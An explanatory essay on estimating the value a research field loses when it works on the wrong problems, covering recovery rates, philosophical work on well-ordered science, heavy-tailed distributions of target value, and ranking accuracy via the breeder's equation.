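# The cost of a misordered research agenda: estimating the value lost when a field works on the wrong targets

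## What a misordered agenda is and how its cost is defined

A research agenda is the set of problems a scientific field works on and the share of money and people each one receives. An agenda is misordered when problems where further work would bring large benefits receive a smaller share than problems where it would bring small ones. The cost of the misordering is the extra benefit the same budget would have produced in a better order. This cost can be large even when none of the research is bad. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observes in *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?* that a line of inquiry whose methods pass every moral test can still be the wrong one to pursue, because its resources would achieve more elsewhere.

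People working on science policy have worried about misordered agendas since governments became the main funders of research. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, first published in 1963, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1964) expected science to demand more than society could give it. Governments would then have to choose between fields with no common measure, such as high-energy physics and oceanography, and he proposed criteria for choosing. Estimating the cost of a bad choice also requires putting numbers on the alternatives.

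### The terms

A *target* is a problem or question that a field can work on, such as a disease, a conjecture or a missing measurement technique. A *priority list* is a ranking of targets that funders or researchers intend as a guide to where effort should go. The *value* of a target is the expected benefit of the next unit of research on it, under a stated measure of benefit.

A priority list needs to rank targets by what the next unit of money or talent would achieve. One more researcher may add little to an enormously important problem if thousands already work on it, or if nobody knows how to start. In *Two Open Letters*, Weisskopf and Weinberg argued in 1964 about the merits of high-energy physics. Weinberg framed the issue as how fast society should push the field relative to its competitors. He also refused to accept relativity as a precedent for expensive physics, partly because relativity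 had been cheap. Both remarks concern the return on additional resources.

Two more definitions turn a choice of targets into a number:

recovery rate = value of the targets chosen ÷ value that a perfect ranking would have obtained from the same budget

misordering cost = 1 − recovery rate

### Five targets and money for two

Suppose a field has five targets, A to E, worth 100, 30, 10, 3 and 1. Each requires the same resources, and the field has enough for two. With a perfect ranking, the field picks A and B, for a total value of 130.

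| Targets funded | Value | Recovery rate | Misordering cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 130 | 100% | 0% |
| A and C | 110 | 85% | 15% |
| A and E | 101 | 78% | 22% |
| Two at random (average) | 57.6 | 44% | 56% |
| B and C | 40 | 31% | 69% |
| D and E | 4 | 3% | 97% |

Of the ten possible pairs, the four that include A recover at least 78%, and the six that leave it out recover at most 31%. Swapping D and E on the list loses nothing, since the field funds neither. Swapping A and B also loses nothing, because the field funds both, but if it had money for only one target, the same swap would lose 70%. So an error near the top loses a lot of value when it pushes a valuable target below the funding line, while errors among the minor targets lose little.

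Counting mistakes is therefore a poor way to judge a single list. The order A, E, D, C, B puts four of the five targets in the wrong place, and its rank correlation with the true order (the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1) is zero, yet it recovers 78%. The order B, C, A, D, E has a rank correlation of 0.7 but recovers only 31%. Over many lists, those with a higher correlation do recover more on average, but on a short list the amount recovered depends almost entirely on A's position.

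The order matters because the targets differ in value; if all five were worth the same, no ordering could lose anything. The values are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few targets account for a large share of the total (A alone accounts for 69%).

The numbers so far have been *expected values*, meaning what a well-informed judge could reasonably think each target worth before the work. *Realised value* is what a target turned out to be worth, and it can differ greatly from the expected value. Suppose A's 100 is really a one-in-ten chance of 1,000. Nine times out of ten A yields nothing, and the field that chose A and B ends up with 30. A critic looking back can then say that B and C would have given 40 and calculate a misordering cost of 25%, even though the field's decision was correct. An estimate based on realised values therefore mixes the effects of poor judgment and bad luck. Luck averages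 out over many targets, but slowly when rare successes account for most of the value.

In *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher raises a further difficulty that averaging does not solve. A field's sense of what is significant changes between setting an agenda and getting the results, so people may judge the results by a radically different measure of value from the one they started with. He distinguishes between asking whether an activity succeeded and asking whether people did as well as they could given their limited view, and he uses the second question to define a good agenda. That seems right for judging decisions, but anyone estimating what a field delivered needs to use realised values and should say so.

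### Omission, misranking and lists that nobody follows

A field can end up with B and C, and a recovery rate of 31%, for different reasons. One is *omission*, the absence of a worthwhile target from the priority list. If nobody has thought of A, the list is B, C, D, E, which is in the right order, so an auditor who checks only the order won't notice that A is missing. Another is that A is on the list but the assessors have ranked it third. Or the list may correctly put A first, but researchers work on B and C anyway because grants, equipment and careers favor those targets.

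These faults cause the same loss but need very different remedies. A field that omits targets needs to search for new ones, one that misranks them needs to assess them better, and one that ignores its list needs different incentives. Fixing one fault may also achieve nothing while another persists. For example, improving the list does not help if the field ignores it.

Omission is the hardest of these to see, and Kitcher explains how it can perpetuate itself. He offers the contraceptive pill as a possible example for sociologists to check. If men would have preferred a pill for women, women would have preferred a pill for men, and the original research followed the men's wishes, then the female pill has a head start. Even if both lines of research later receive equal funds, the male pill will probably have higher costs and worse side effects, so women may sensibly choose the female pill.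 They never get the choice they wanted, and anyone who studies present demand will see no gap. Because early neglect lowers the neglected target's value today, an estimate based on today's values will miss the loss from the original omission.

Misranking has several sources. Kitcher worries that voters and politicians may undervalue questions whose importance only specialists can see, though he adds that a scientist's failure to win funds does not prove that this has happened. Leaving the ranking to specialists does not solve the problem, because leading scientists in different fields produce different lists, each giving prominence to the author's own field. Kitcher sees no reason to settle the disagreement by majority vote, since a few informed people may recognise a merit that everyone else has missed.

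Kitcher's main example of effort going to the wrong places is medical research. Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, cites the "10/90 gap", in which 10% of the world's research resources go to diseases that make up 90% of the disease burden. If the other 90% of resources go to the remaining 10% of the burden, the favoured diseases receive 81 times as much per unit of burden as the neglected ones. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, wrote that many conditions of the world's poor receive a hundredth of their fair share or less. He blames policymakers who serve powerful constituencies, and scientists who follow the questions that fascinate them.

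Both figures compare spending with burden, but the value of a target also depends on what further research could do about the disease. Neither figure therefore measures the cost of misordering. Kitcher's fair-share principle, which apportions research money by burden, applies only to diseases that are equally tractable. A disease that gets a hundredth of its fair share may be one where a little money would achieve a lot, or one where nobody has a promising lead.

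A field can also be right to ignore a list. Departing from one is an error only where the list is better than the local knowledge it would override. *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi's defence of scientific self-government, compares researchers to people working on a jigsaw puzzle together. Each watches for the place where a piece will fit after the others have moved, and Polanyi argues that putting a single authority in charge would reduce the group's effectiveness to that of one person. Kitcher gives a more modest version of the point. If chemists racing to find the structure of an important molecule can choose between a safe method and a risky one, some will switch to the risky one simply because fewer rivals are using it, and the community may come close to the best division of labour without anyone planning it. He does not trust this mechanism very far, because the same desire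 for acclaim can lead researchers to jump to conclusions that suit popular prejudice.

### What an estimator has to settle first

The arithmetic above took the values as given. In practice, an estimator makes three choices before assigning any values, and each can change the answer substantially.

The cost of a misordered agenda depends partly on the unit of benefit. Suppose the five values measure total suffering relieved, and C is a disease of very poor people. An estimator who counts relief to the poorest five times over will raise C's value from 10 to 50. The best pair is then A and C, worth 150. Although the diseases and the research are the same, the pair A and B falls from 100% of the best achievable value to 87%, and B and C rises from 31% to 53%.

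*Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) lists several principles that reasonable people might use to set priorities in medical research. They might minimise total suffering, or favour those who are worst off. They might put equal effort into two diseases even though one is much harder to treat, reasoning that which disease a person gets is morally arbitrary. They might even spend more on the harder disease to equalise the expected results. Each principle gives a different order from the same medical facts, so an estimate of misordering cost means very little unless its unit is stated.

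The estimator must also decide how finely to divide the targets. Suppose planners see only broad areas, with A and E together in one, B and C in another, and D on its own. They have money for two targets, which pays for one of the double areas, and they choose the first. It is worth 101 and the other double area is worth 40, so the recovery rate on their list is 100%. On the five-target list, the same decision has a recovery rate of only 78%, because half the money went to E. A coarse list omits the losses within each area, so comparing whole disciplines will tend to show less misordering than comparing individual problems.

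Dividing an agenda into finer targets requires more separate judgments of value, and these become less reliable as the evidence for each gets thinner. An estimate that stays within one field uses a much less contentious unit of value than one that compares fields. Larroulet Philippi grants that a single measure such as suffering may serve within medicine, but sees no simple principle for ranking health against education or cosmology.

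Last comes the comparison allocation, the spending pattern against which the estimator measures the present one. Take a field that currently funds A and C, for 110:

- Against the ideal allocation of 130, it loses 15%.
- Measured from the present allocation, perfect reordering would raise output by 18%.
- Against a random pick, worth 57.6 on average, the field has captured 72% of what ranking could add to chance, and has missed 28%.

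These figures are close enough that confusing them does little harm, but the gap widens when the agenda is bad. For a field that funds B and C, a misordering cost of 69% and a possible gain of 225% describe the same shortfall of 90 points, and a reader who sees only the second number may think the situation is several times more serious. Neither percentage shows that the field is also doing worse than chance. Misordering cost always compares the present allocation with the ideal. For someone deciding whether to pay for a reform, the natural baseline is the present allocation, while a random baseline shows whether the existing list is better than chance.

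### Whose values set the right order

Every figure so far assumes a correct order of targets, so we need criteria for ranking them. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* sets out Weinberg's criteria in two groups. The internal criteria come from within the scientific field and are whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria come from outside the field and concern why society should pay for it. They are technological merit, scientific merit and social merit. By scientific merit, Weinberg meant how much a field contributes to and illuminates neighbouring disciplines, other things being equal. In the terms used here, the internal criteria concern the chance that the next unit of research will succeed, and the external criteria concern how much success would be worth.

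The exchange of letters in 1964 was an early test of how far such criteria can settle priorities. Victor Weisskopf, then director-general of the European physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria and even the sharpened definition of scientific merit. He agreed that high-energy physics had little technological merit and considerable social merit as a field for international collaboration, but he rejected Weinberg's low mark for its scientific merit. He argued that protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, so a science of their structure could hardly be remote from other sciences, and that the violent events astronomers had just found in the centres of galaxies probably involved subnuclear particles. Weinberg replied that few other sciences were held up by a lack of results from high-energy physics, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up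 all of physical science.

Two eminent physicists shared a definition and most of the facts but still ranked the same target differently. Criteria of this sort specify what assessors should look at, but not what values to assign.

Kitcher tries to say what would. Science is *well-ordered*, in his term, when its agenda matches the one that an ideal deliberation among representatives of the whole society would produce. (He extends the idea to the ethics of experiments and the use of results, which matter less here.) He rejects a simple vote on projects, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because people's untrained preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance. His deliberation runs in stages:

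1. Representatives of the different viewpoints in a society learn what each possible line of research might bring, in knowledge and in practical benefit, and revise their wishes accordingly. He calls the results tutored preferences.
2. They explain these preferences to one another, take account of one another's needs, and draw up a common list of desired outcomes with a weight on each. If they cannot agree, they vote.
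3. Disinterested experts estimate the probability that each project would deliver those outcomes. Anyone with a personal stake in a project may not judge it, a rule that would have excluded Weisskopf from judging high-energy physics.
4. An arbitrator works out, for each possible budget, the distribution of resources with the highest expected value, leaving out research that would violate anyone's rights.
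5. The representatives choose the budget, and with it the agenda.

Combining the public's weights with experts' probabilities gives each project an expected value, and the fourth step picks the best set of projects that fits the budget. The value of Kitcher's ideal agenda is, in effect, the denominator of the recovery rate.

Critics soon objected that such an idealised standard cannot guide real science policy. Kitcher answered that they had confused an ideal with a procedure for reaching it. He proposed that real institutions aim for the results the deliberation would have produced, not that anyone actually hold it, and he thought empirical research should identify institutions that do this. According to Larroulet Philippi, Kitcher later added that attempts at improvement would be "leaps in the dark" without some idea of the destination, and offered the fair-share principle as an example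 of guidance the ideal provides.

Larroulet Philippi's own objection is that, even if the ideal is an outcome and no one needs to copy the procedure, nobody can know what that outcome is. He compares Kitcher's deliberators with the imaginary ones of the political philosopher John Rawls, who choose principles of justice from a short list without knowing their own position in society. Philosophers still dispute what Rawls's deliberators would choose. Kitcher's have to speak for every perspective, including those of people not yet born, and produce a complete list of projects with an amount for each. The fair-share principle does not follow from the set-up either, since the deliberators might equally well favour the worst off. A panel of real citizens would not settle the outcome, because no real panel has the knowledge or the mutual devotion that the ideal requires. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher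 on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all.

The objection about knowledge is strong, and it applies to any recovery rate as much as to Kitcher, because calculating a recovery rate requires a figure for the best that the budget could have done. The objection is weaker against comparisons with the present. Larroulet Philippi, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, points out that people can recognise a reduction in discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, researchers in a field that funds C and D can see that replacing D with B would add 27 points, even if they have never heard of A.

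Kitcher's later practical proposals are of this comparative kind. He suggests a systematic survey of what science has achieved and which lines of research look promising, an equally broad review of human needs, and a representative group that has studied both and tries to balance them. He claims only that such a group would correct some present biases, not that it would find the ideal agenda. Estimating a misordering cost also requires a figure for the value of the best affordable set. An estimator can produce that figure without knowing which targets belong to the set, provided there is evidence of how unequal the values of targets generally are.

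## Estimating how unequal the targets are

Estimating how unequal a field's targets are requires a distribution, which describes how many targets lie at each level of value. Researchers usually describe the values of projects, inventions and treatments with a lognormal distribution or a power law. These values are far more unequal than adult heights, which follow a normal distribution, with nearly everyone close to the average and nobody ten times as tall as anyone else.

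### Lognormal and power-law values

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The *spread* (σ) of a set of targets is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their values, which measures how far those logarithms typically lie from their average. About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the middle, and a distance between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between values. About two thirds of the targets are therefore within a factor of 2.7 of the median target when σ = 1, and within a factor of 7.4 when σ = 2. The five targets in the earlier example, worth between 1 and 100, have a spread of about 1.6.

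Values tend towards a lognormal distribution when they are products of many independent factors, because the logarithms of the factors add up and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. A target's value might be the number of people who have a problem, times the benefit to each, times the chance that the next unit of work succeeds. If the logarithms of these three factors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. It is smaller if the biggest problems also tend to be the hardest.

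For a large set of lognormal targets, a short formula gives the share of total value held by the top fraction p:

share of the top p = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point that has a proportion p of the curve above it. For the top tenth, z is 1.28. With σ = 1 the formula gives Φ(−0.28), or 39%, and with σ = 2 it gives Φ(0.72), or 76%. With σ = 0 it gives 10%, as it should when all targets are equal.

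The formula works because weighting each target by its value shifts the bell curve right by σ standard deviations without changing its width. A cut-off z standard deviations above the middle of the original curve is therefore only z − σ standard deviations above the middle of the weighted curve.

| σ | Top 1% holds | Top 10% holds | Top 20% holds | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 37% | 1.1 |
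| 1 | 9% | 39% | 56% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 59% | 74% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 88% | 7.4 |
| 2.5 | 57% | 89% | 95% | 23 |

The last column uses a second formula, mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2). Both formulas can be solved for σ, so you can calculate it from either a published top share or a published mean and median. The familiar rule that 20% of the items hold 80% of the value corresponds to σ = 1.7.

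A power law has an even heavier tail. The fraction of targets worth more than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest value and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. Doubling the threshold x removes the same proportion of the targets above it, however high the threshold is. In a lognormal distribution, that proportion grows as the threshold rises. With σ = 1.7, about 68% of the targets above the median are worth at least twice the median, but only about 27% of those above 100 times the median are worth at least 200 times the median.

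Under a power law with α above 1, the top fraction p of targets holds p^(1 − 1/α) of the value. With α = 1.16, the top 20% hold 80% of the value, as they do under a lognormal with σ = 1.7. But the top 1% hold 53% under the power law and 26% under the lognormal. Two estimates could therefore agree on the share held by the top 20% and differ by a factor of two on the share held by the top 1%.

### Evidence from solutions to known problems

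Global health has the best-known data. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) used cost-effectiveness estimates for 108 health interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2). The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which combines years of life lost with years lived in poor health, weighted by severity. The interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. If a funder spent equally on all 108, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefit, which implies a σ of 1.7.

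Ord stresses that the best intervention achieves about 15,000 times as much as the worst. That ratio is a poor guide to the cost of misordering because it depends on how bad the worst intervention is, and a field loses almost nothing by confusing two very poor targets. Ord allows that the real differences may be smaller than the estimated ones, but he notes that a factor of 150 would remain if the best interventions were ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better.

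Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern elsewhere in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a collection of all the comparisons he could find. It gives the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms for each dataset, and multiplying by 2.3 converts these to σ:

| Solutions compared | σ |
|---|---|
| Public health programmes in the UK (about 200) | 2.6 |
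| Health interventions in developing countries, two World Health Organization datasets | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| Health interventions in developing countries, DCP2 | 2.2 |
| The same, third edition | 1.7 |
| US social programmes with positive benefits (about 300) | 1.6 |
| US criminal justice programmes alone | 1.2 |
| Ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions (about 20) | 1.4 |
| School interventions in the UK | 1.2 |
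| Ways to raise voter turnout (19) | 0.9 |

DCP2 has a σ of 2.2 in this table, but Ord's top share implies 1.7. The two would agree if the values were exactly lognormal and the sample very large. A standard deviation of logarithms gives as much weight to the very bad interventions as to the very good ones, so a long tail of poor ones raises it. A sample of about a hundred also tends to miss the rarest large values, which lowers the top share. The top share is the better guide to misordering cost because the recovery rate depends heavily on the best targets.

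One entry in the collection looks wrong, so the table above omits it. For 41 education programmes in poorer countries, 80,000 Hours gives a standard deviation equivalent to σ = 1.2 but a mean 11 times the median, which would require a σ of about 2.2.

Todd finds the datasets closer to lognormal than to normal, but he cannot rule out a power law, because samples of this size rarely distinguish a power law from a lognormal. A lognormal also has only positive values, so it cannot represent harmful effects. The table leaves out the US social programmes that made people worse off, which were about 19% of the total.

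A possible counterexample is AidGrade, a database of studies in international development, where effect sizes are roughly normally distributed. Todd answers that curing a fifth of people of a cold has the same effect size as curing a fifth of people of cancer, and that effect sizes don't account for cost. In the DCP2 data, dividing each intervention's benefit by its cost increased the spread. He expects that AidGrade's figures would become lognormal if adjusted for both the seriousness of the outcome and cost, which is plausible, but he has not tested it. The value of a research target is also a benefit per unit of resources, so an estimate that compares only the importance of problems may get the spread wrong.

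### Evidence from patents and clinical trials

Inventions are a closer match to research targets than bednet programmes are. A bednet programme applies a known solution, while a research target is a question whose answer may turn out to be useless. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight data sets on the returns to inventions and innovations from firms and universities. The top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the total return, which implies a σ between 1.2 and 2.8.

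Some of the most detailed figures come from asking people what their patents are worth. Gambardella (2023), in *Private and social functions of patents*, compares three such surveys. In one of them, PatVal-EU, inventors in six European countries chose among ten price bands, from under €30,000 to over €300 million, to give the lowest price at which the owner would have sold the patent to a competitor on the day of grant. From the 8,217 answers, the estimated mean was about €3.1 million and the median about €400,000, so σ is about 2.0. In a later survey, InnoS&T, respondents valued whole groups of technically connected patents. The mean of the 15,311 answers was about €10.5 million and the median about €590,000, which gives a σ of 2.4.

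These figures assume that patent values follow a lognormal distribution. The researchers fitted a lognormal curve to the bands and calculated the mean from the curve, so the mean includes a tail that few patents in the sample reached. The assumption has some support, since *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports that Schankerman (1998) found the lognormal fitted patent values better than the other distributions he tested, in all four technology groups he studied. The samples also contain too many important patents, and the figures measure the owners' profits rather than the benefit to society.

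The oldest of the three surveys shows how much the top of a distribution can depend on a few guesses. Scherer and Harhoff asked German firms about 772 patents that their owners had renewed for the full term. Gambardella reports that five patents in the highest band, above 50 million marks, held 54% of the total value. His own rough estimate of the mean counts patents in that band at 75 million marks each, which would give the five only about 11%. A 54% share implies a σ of 2.6, while an 11% share implies a σ of 1.3.

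There is much less evidence on publicly funded research. In 2006 the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS) published an evaluation of all 28 late-stage clinical trials it had supported between 1977 and 2000. A team led by S. Claiborne Johnston used data on how widely doctors used each tested treatment, its costs and its health effects to project the benefits over ten years. NINDS (2006) put the total at more than $15 billion. Two trials, or 7% of them, accounted for about 80% of that total, at more than $6 billion each. One tested a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, and the other tested a drug that prevents brain haemorrhage in premature babies.

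The top two trials' share of the measured benefits may overstate their share of all benefits, because the team had usable data for only eight trials and counted the benefits of the other 20 as zero. If those 20 were worth an average of $0.5 billion each, for example, the total would rise to about $25 billion and the top two's share would fall to about 48%. The study is still valuable because it began with every trial in the programme. *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes*, a review of such evaluations, describes it as apparently the only study of financial returns that tried to identify the health gains from each project.

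Evaluations that look only at successes cannot show how widely the value of research targets varies. The Australian Clinical Trials Alliance's *Economic evaluation of investigator-initiated clinical trials conducted by networks* (2017) found a gross benefit of about A$2 billion from 25 trials, assuming that 65% of eligible patients received the better treatment for a year. The evaluators had chosen those 25 for their high impact from more than 460 trials overseen by three networks.

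### Removing noise and luck

The value that better ranking could capture depends on how much the targets' expected values differ. These spreads also include variation from errors in the estimates and from luck in how the work turned out, so none of them can go straight into an estimate of the value lost to misordering.

Errors make a set of targets look more unequal than it is. If ten targets were all worth the same and an assessor estimated each one badly, the estimates would still differ. When the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of the logarithms simply add, so

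true variance = observed variance − error variance

In an example with invented numbers, a set of estimates has an observed σ of 2, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 4.5. The observed variance is 4 and the error variance is 2.25, which leaves a true variance of 1.75 and a true σ of about 1.3. Correcting for the errors lowers the share of value held by the top tenth from 76% to 52%.

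The error variance is hard to estimate. One way is to have two teams value the same targets independently. If the teams are equally accurate, the variance of the differences between their logarithmic estimates is twice the error variance, so it would be 4.5 in this illustration. This method misses any error the teams share, such as error from a flawed trial they both relied on, so the variance left after the subtraction still overstates how unequal the targets are.

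Real errors can be at least this big. 80,000 Hours cites work by Eva Vivalt on development programmes, in which a new study's result typically differed from the average of earlier similar studies by almost 100%. Some of those results were negative, so they have no logarithm and do not translate directly into an error variance. The noise can also be expressed as a correlation. If the logarithms of the estimates and the true values have a correlation of r, and the errors are again unrelated to the true values, the true σ is r times the observed one. Todd thinks the DCP2 estimates are much noisier than a correlation of 0.9 would imply, and tries 0.5. That would reduce the DCP2 σ from 2.2 to 1.1 and the top tenth's share from 82% to 43%.

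He also follows one estimate over time. DCP2 credited insecticide-treated bednets with 90 DALYs averted per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell's figures implied about 6, a fifteenfold drop that Todd attributes mostly to errors in the original and partly to the best opportunities having gone. It is tempting to conclude that the spread has shrunk as well. But if every intervention fell fifteenfold under the same scrutiny, σ would not change at all, and Todd points out that nobody knows how far the mean and median would have fallen. (Picking an item because its estimate is high also makes a fall likely, an effect that belongs with the analysis of ranking errors.)

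The same subtraction can remove luck. A target's realised value is its expected value multiplied by a luck factor, and if luck is unrelated to expected value, the variances of their logarithms add too. The method fails for work that produced nothing measurable, because zero has no logarithm, and a great deal of research falls into this group. Anyone estimating inequality in that case has to compare the average results of groups of targets.

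Other distortions have the opposite effect, making the data understate the spread. Researchers tend to study solutions that already look promising, so the hopeless ones never enter the data. Trials also rarely cover lobbying or research itself, where 80,000 Hours expects some of the highest values to be. But funders may have already funded the best options, as they largely have with childhood vaccination, which would narrow the spread among the remaining targets.

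### Are expected values heavy-tailed, or only results?

Most people agree that results are very unequal but disagree about how much of the inequality anyone could have predicted. If nearly all of it was luck, a badly ordered agenda loses little value, because the targets had similar expected value when the field chose among them.

*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarises an argument, which it attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that theory and observation both suggest some causes are worth orders of magnitude more than others, even when judged in advance. The theory is that value is a product of factors, some of which are visible before any work begins. For example, an assessor can know that one disease kills a thousand times as many people as another without knowing whether either has a cure. Todd adds that charitable work has no efficient market. Investors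 buy an underpriced share until the bargain disappears, but few funders look for neglected problems in the same way, so large differences can persist.

The observations are weaker support, because payoffs can be very unequal even when expected values are the same. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a lottery in which a thousand people each buy a ticket and one wins, though every ticket had the same expected value. A similar process could have produced much of the evidence on inventions and trials. Scherer and Harhoff advise technology programmes to support many projects and tolerate numerous failures, which makes most sense if sponsors cannot pick the winners in advance. Comparing the patent surveys does not settle the question. The German survey asked what firms would have accepted for a patent had they known its later profits, while PatVal-EU asked for the price on the day of grant. But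 inventors answering PatVal-EU also knew something of what had happened since, and the values of the top German patents are too uncertain for a comparison.

Smallpox eradication is a useful test of whether luck can explain large differences in cost-effectiveness. Ord puts its cost at about $1.5 billion for more than 100 million lives saved, or less than $15 a life. Todd observes that success was not guaranteed, so the expected cost per life was higher. If the chance of success had been one in ten, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the expected cost on Ord's figures would have been about $150 a life. That is still far below the nearly $5,000 that GiveWell estimates for bednets in some countries, so ordinary bad odds would not explain the difference. But smallpox is an example chosen in hindsight, and a fair test would include the eradication campaigns that failed.

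Both sides can accept the same data, because a realised σ of 2 is compatible with an expected σ anywhere from 0 to 2. The expected σ also depends on the evidence available to whoever is judging the targets. If a pilot study separates good prospects from bad, researchers can predict some of the differences that had previously been luck, and use them to rank the targets.

To tell whether targets differ in expected value or only in luck, researchers would need forecasts of each target's value, recorded before the work began and expressed as amounts, not ranks. They would also need the results of every target, including the failures. They could then sort the targets by forecast and compare the average result in each group. If targets forecast to be worth ten times as much return about ten times as much on average, the expected values are that unequal. If all the groups return about the same,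 the targets have similar expected values and the differences in their results are due to luck. The groups must be large, because if each target has a one-in-twenty chance of a big success, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

Nobody appears to have assembled such a dataset for research, though parts of it exist. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, calculated the expected return on nine proposed cancer trials while a committee was deciding which to put forward for funding. These are the right kind of forecasts, but nine is far too few. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, compared the records of about 4,400 researchers over five years with their records over the next five. Past performance was informative,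 but exceptional contributions were only weakly predictable. However, they converted every score to a percentile rank, which removes the size of the differences, and a researcher's record is not a forecast of a target's value.

Until better data exist, an estimator has to choose a range. In the larger datasets collected by 80,000 Hours, the top 2.5% of solutions are about 8 to 20 times as good as the mean, equivalent to a σ of 1.1 to 2.0. After weighing the distortions, Todd guesses that the true figure for measurable solutions is 3 to 10 times, probably nearer the bottom, and this corresponds to a σ of 0.5 to 1.3. He would widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10 to take in work that resists measurement, which includes most research. (The top of that range is impossible for the best 2.5%, who would hold all the value at 40 times the mean.)

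For a research field with no data of its own, a σ between 0.5 and 2 seems defensible, with 1 to 1.5 as the central range. The patent surveys' values of 2.0 to 2.4 are closer to an upper bound, because they include noise and some hindsight. As σ rises from 0.5 to 2, the top tenth of targets goes from holding 22% of the value to 76%, so using a single σ makes an estimate of misordering cost look more precise than the evidence allows.

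## Calculating the loss from ranking errors and omissions

The value a perfect ranking could capture depends on how unequal a field's targets are, and the share a real ranking captures depends on how closely the assessors' scores follow the true values. Breeders and personnel researchers worked out the basic mathematics decades ago, because they also had to pick the best of many candidates using unreliable scores. The calculations below assume that every target costs the same and receives either one unit of funding or none, so they leave out diminishing returns.

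### When values follow a bell curve

A plant breeder who keeps only the best-scoring plants wants to know how much better the next generation will be. For one round of selection, the *breeder's equation* gives the answer:

average gain = i × ρ × σ

*Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* (Cobb, Juma and colleagues, 2019) credits the equation to the geneticist Jay Lush. For a research agenda, the gain is how much more the funded targets are worth, on average, than targets picked at random. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the average score of the funded targets is above the average score of all targets. It is 1.75 if the field funds the top tenth and 2.67 if it funds the top hundredth. The ranking accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between scores and true values, from 0 for a useless ranking to 1 for a perfect one. In this equation,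 σ is the standard deviation of the true values, not of their logarithms.

The equation follows from a property of bell curves. If a target scores s standard deviations above the mean, its expected value is ρs standard deviations above the mean. The funded targets score an average of i standard deviations above the mean, so their average gain is iρσ, compared with iσ under a perfect ranking. The field therefore captures a share ρ of the possible gain and loses 1 − ρ, whatever fraction of the targets it funds.

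In *A new coefficient*, a paper on choosing employees and students, Brogden (1949) calls this share *selective efficiency*. He had shown earlier that it equals the correlation when candidates' average performance rises in a straight line with their test scores and when scores and performance have distributions of the same shape.

Selective efficiency counts only the gain over a random choice, so it differs from the recovery rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that targets are worth 100 on average with a standard deviation of 20, and that a field funds the top tenth with ρ = 0.5. It gains 17.5 per target out of a possible 35, so its selective efficiency is 50%. Its targets are worth 117.5 on average, and the best tenth would be worth 135, so the recovery rate is 87% and the misordering cost is 13%. The gap is nearly as wide in Brogden's worked example of 51 cases rated from 1 to 7. The average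 rating is 4.0, the 12 selected cases average 4.91, and the best 12 would have averaged 6.02. Selective efficiency is therefore 45%, and the recovery rate is 82%.

Breeders who distrust their scores can keep more candidates to lower the risk of discarding the best ones. Macadamia breeders traditionally take about 20 of every 2,000 seedlings (1%) forward for further testing. *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield in an Australian macadamia breeding population* proposes selecting seedlings by their DNA instead, and raises the share kept to 2.5% to reduce that risk. This lowers the selection intensity from 2.67 to 2.34, so the average gain falls by only 12%. A funder drawing up a shortlist for closer study can also keep more candidates, accepting a lower average gain in return for a smaller risk of dropping the best ones.

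### When values are heavy-tailed

The simple formula for the loss, 1 − ρ, fails when the values do not follow a bell curve. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) constructs a population whose visible trait looks bell-shaped although the inherited part has two peaks. The fraction of the selected parents' advantage that their offspring inherit then depends on the selection cut-off, whereas the standard equation treats it as constant.

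For lognormal values, an estimator can apply the bell-curve reasoning to the logarithms. From here on, σ is again the spread of the targets, and ρ is the correlation between the scores and the logarithms of the true values. The estimator must convert back to the original units, such as lives saved, before adding up the benefits. Brogden objected to reshaping a skewed measure of performance into a bell curve before judging a selection, because the new units have no practical meaning.

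The conversion takes one more step than the formula for top shares:

1. Weighting each target by its value shifts the bell curve of log values up by σ standard deviations, as before.
2. The scores have a correlation of ρ with the log values, so the same weighting shifts the bell curve of scores up by ρσ standard deviations.
3. The funding line is z standard deviations above the middle of the original curve of scores, which puts it z − ρσ above the middle of the weighted curve. The funded targets therefore hold a share Φ(ρσ − z) of all the value.

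A perfect ranking has ρ = 1 and captures Φ(σ − z). Dividing one by the other gives

recovery rate = Φ(ρσ − z) ÷ Φ(σ − z)

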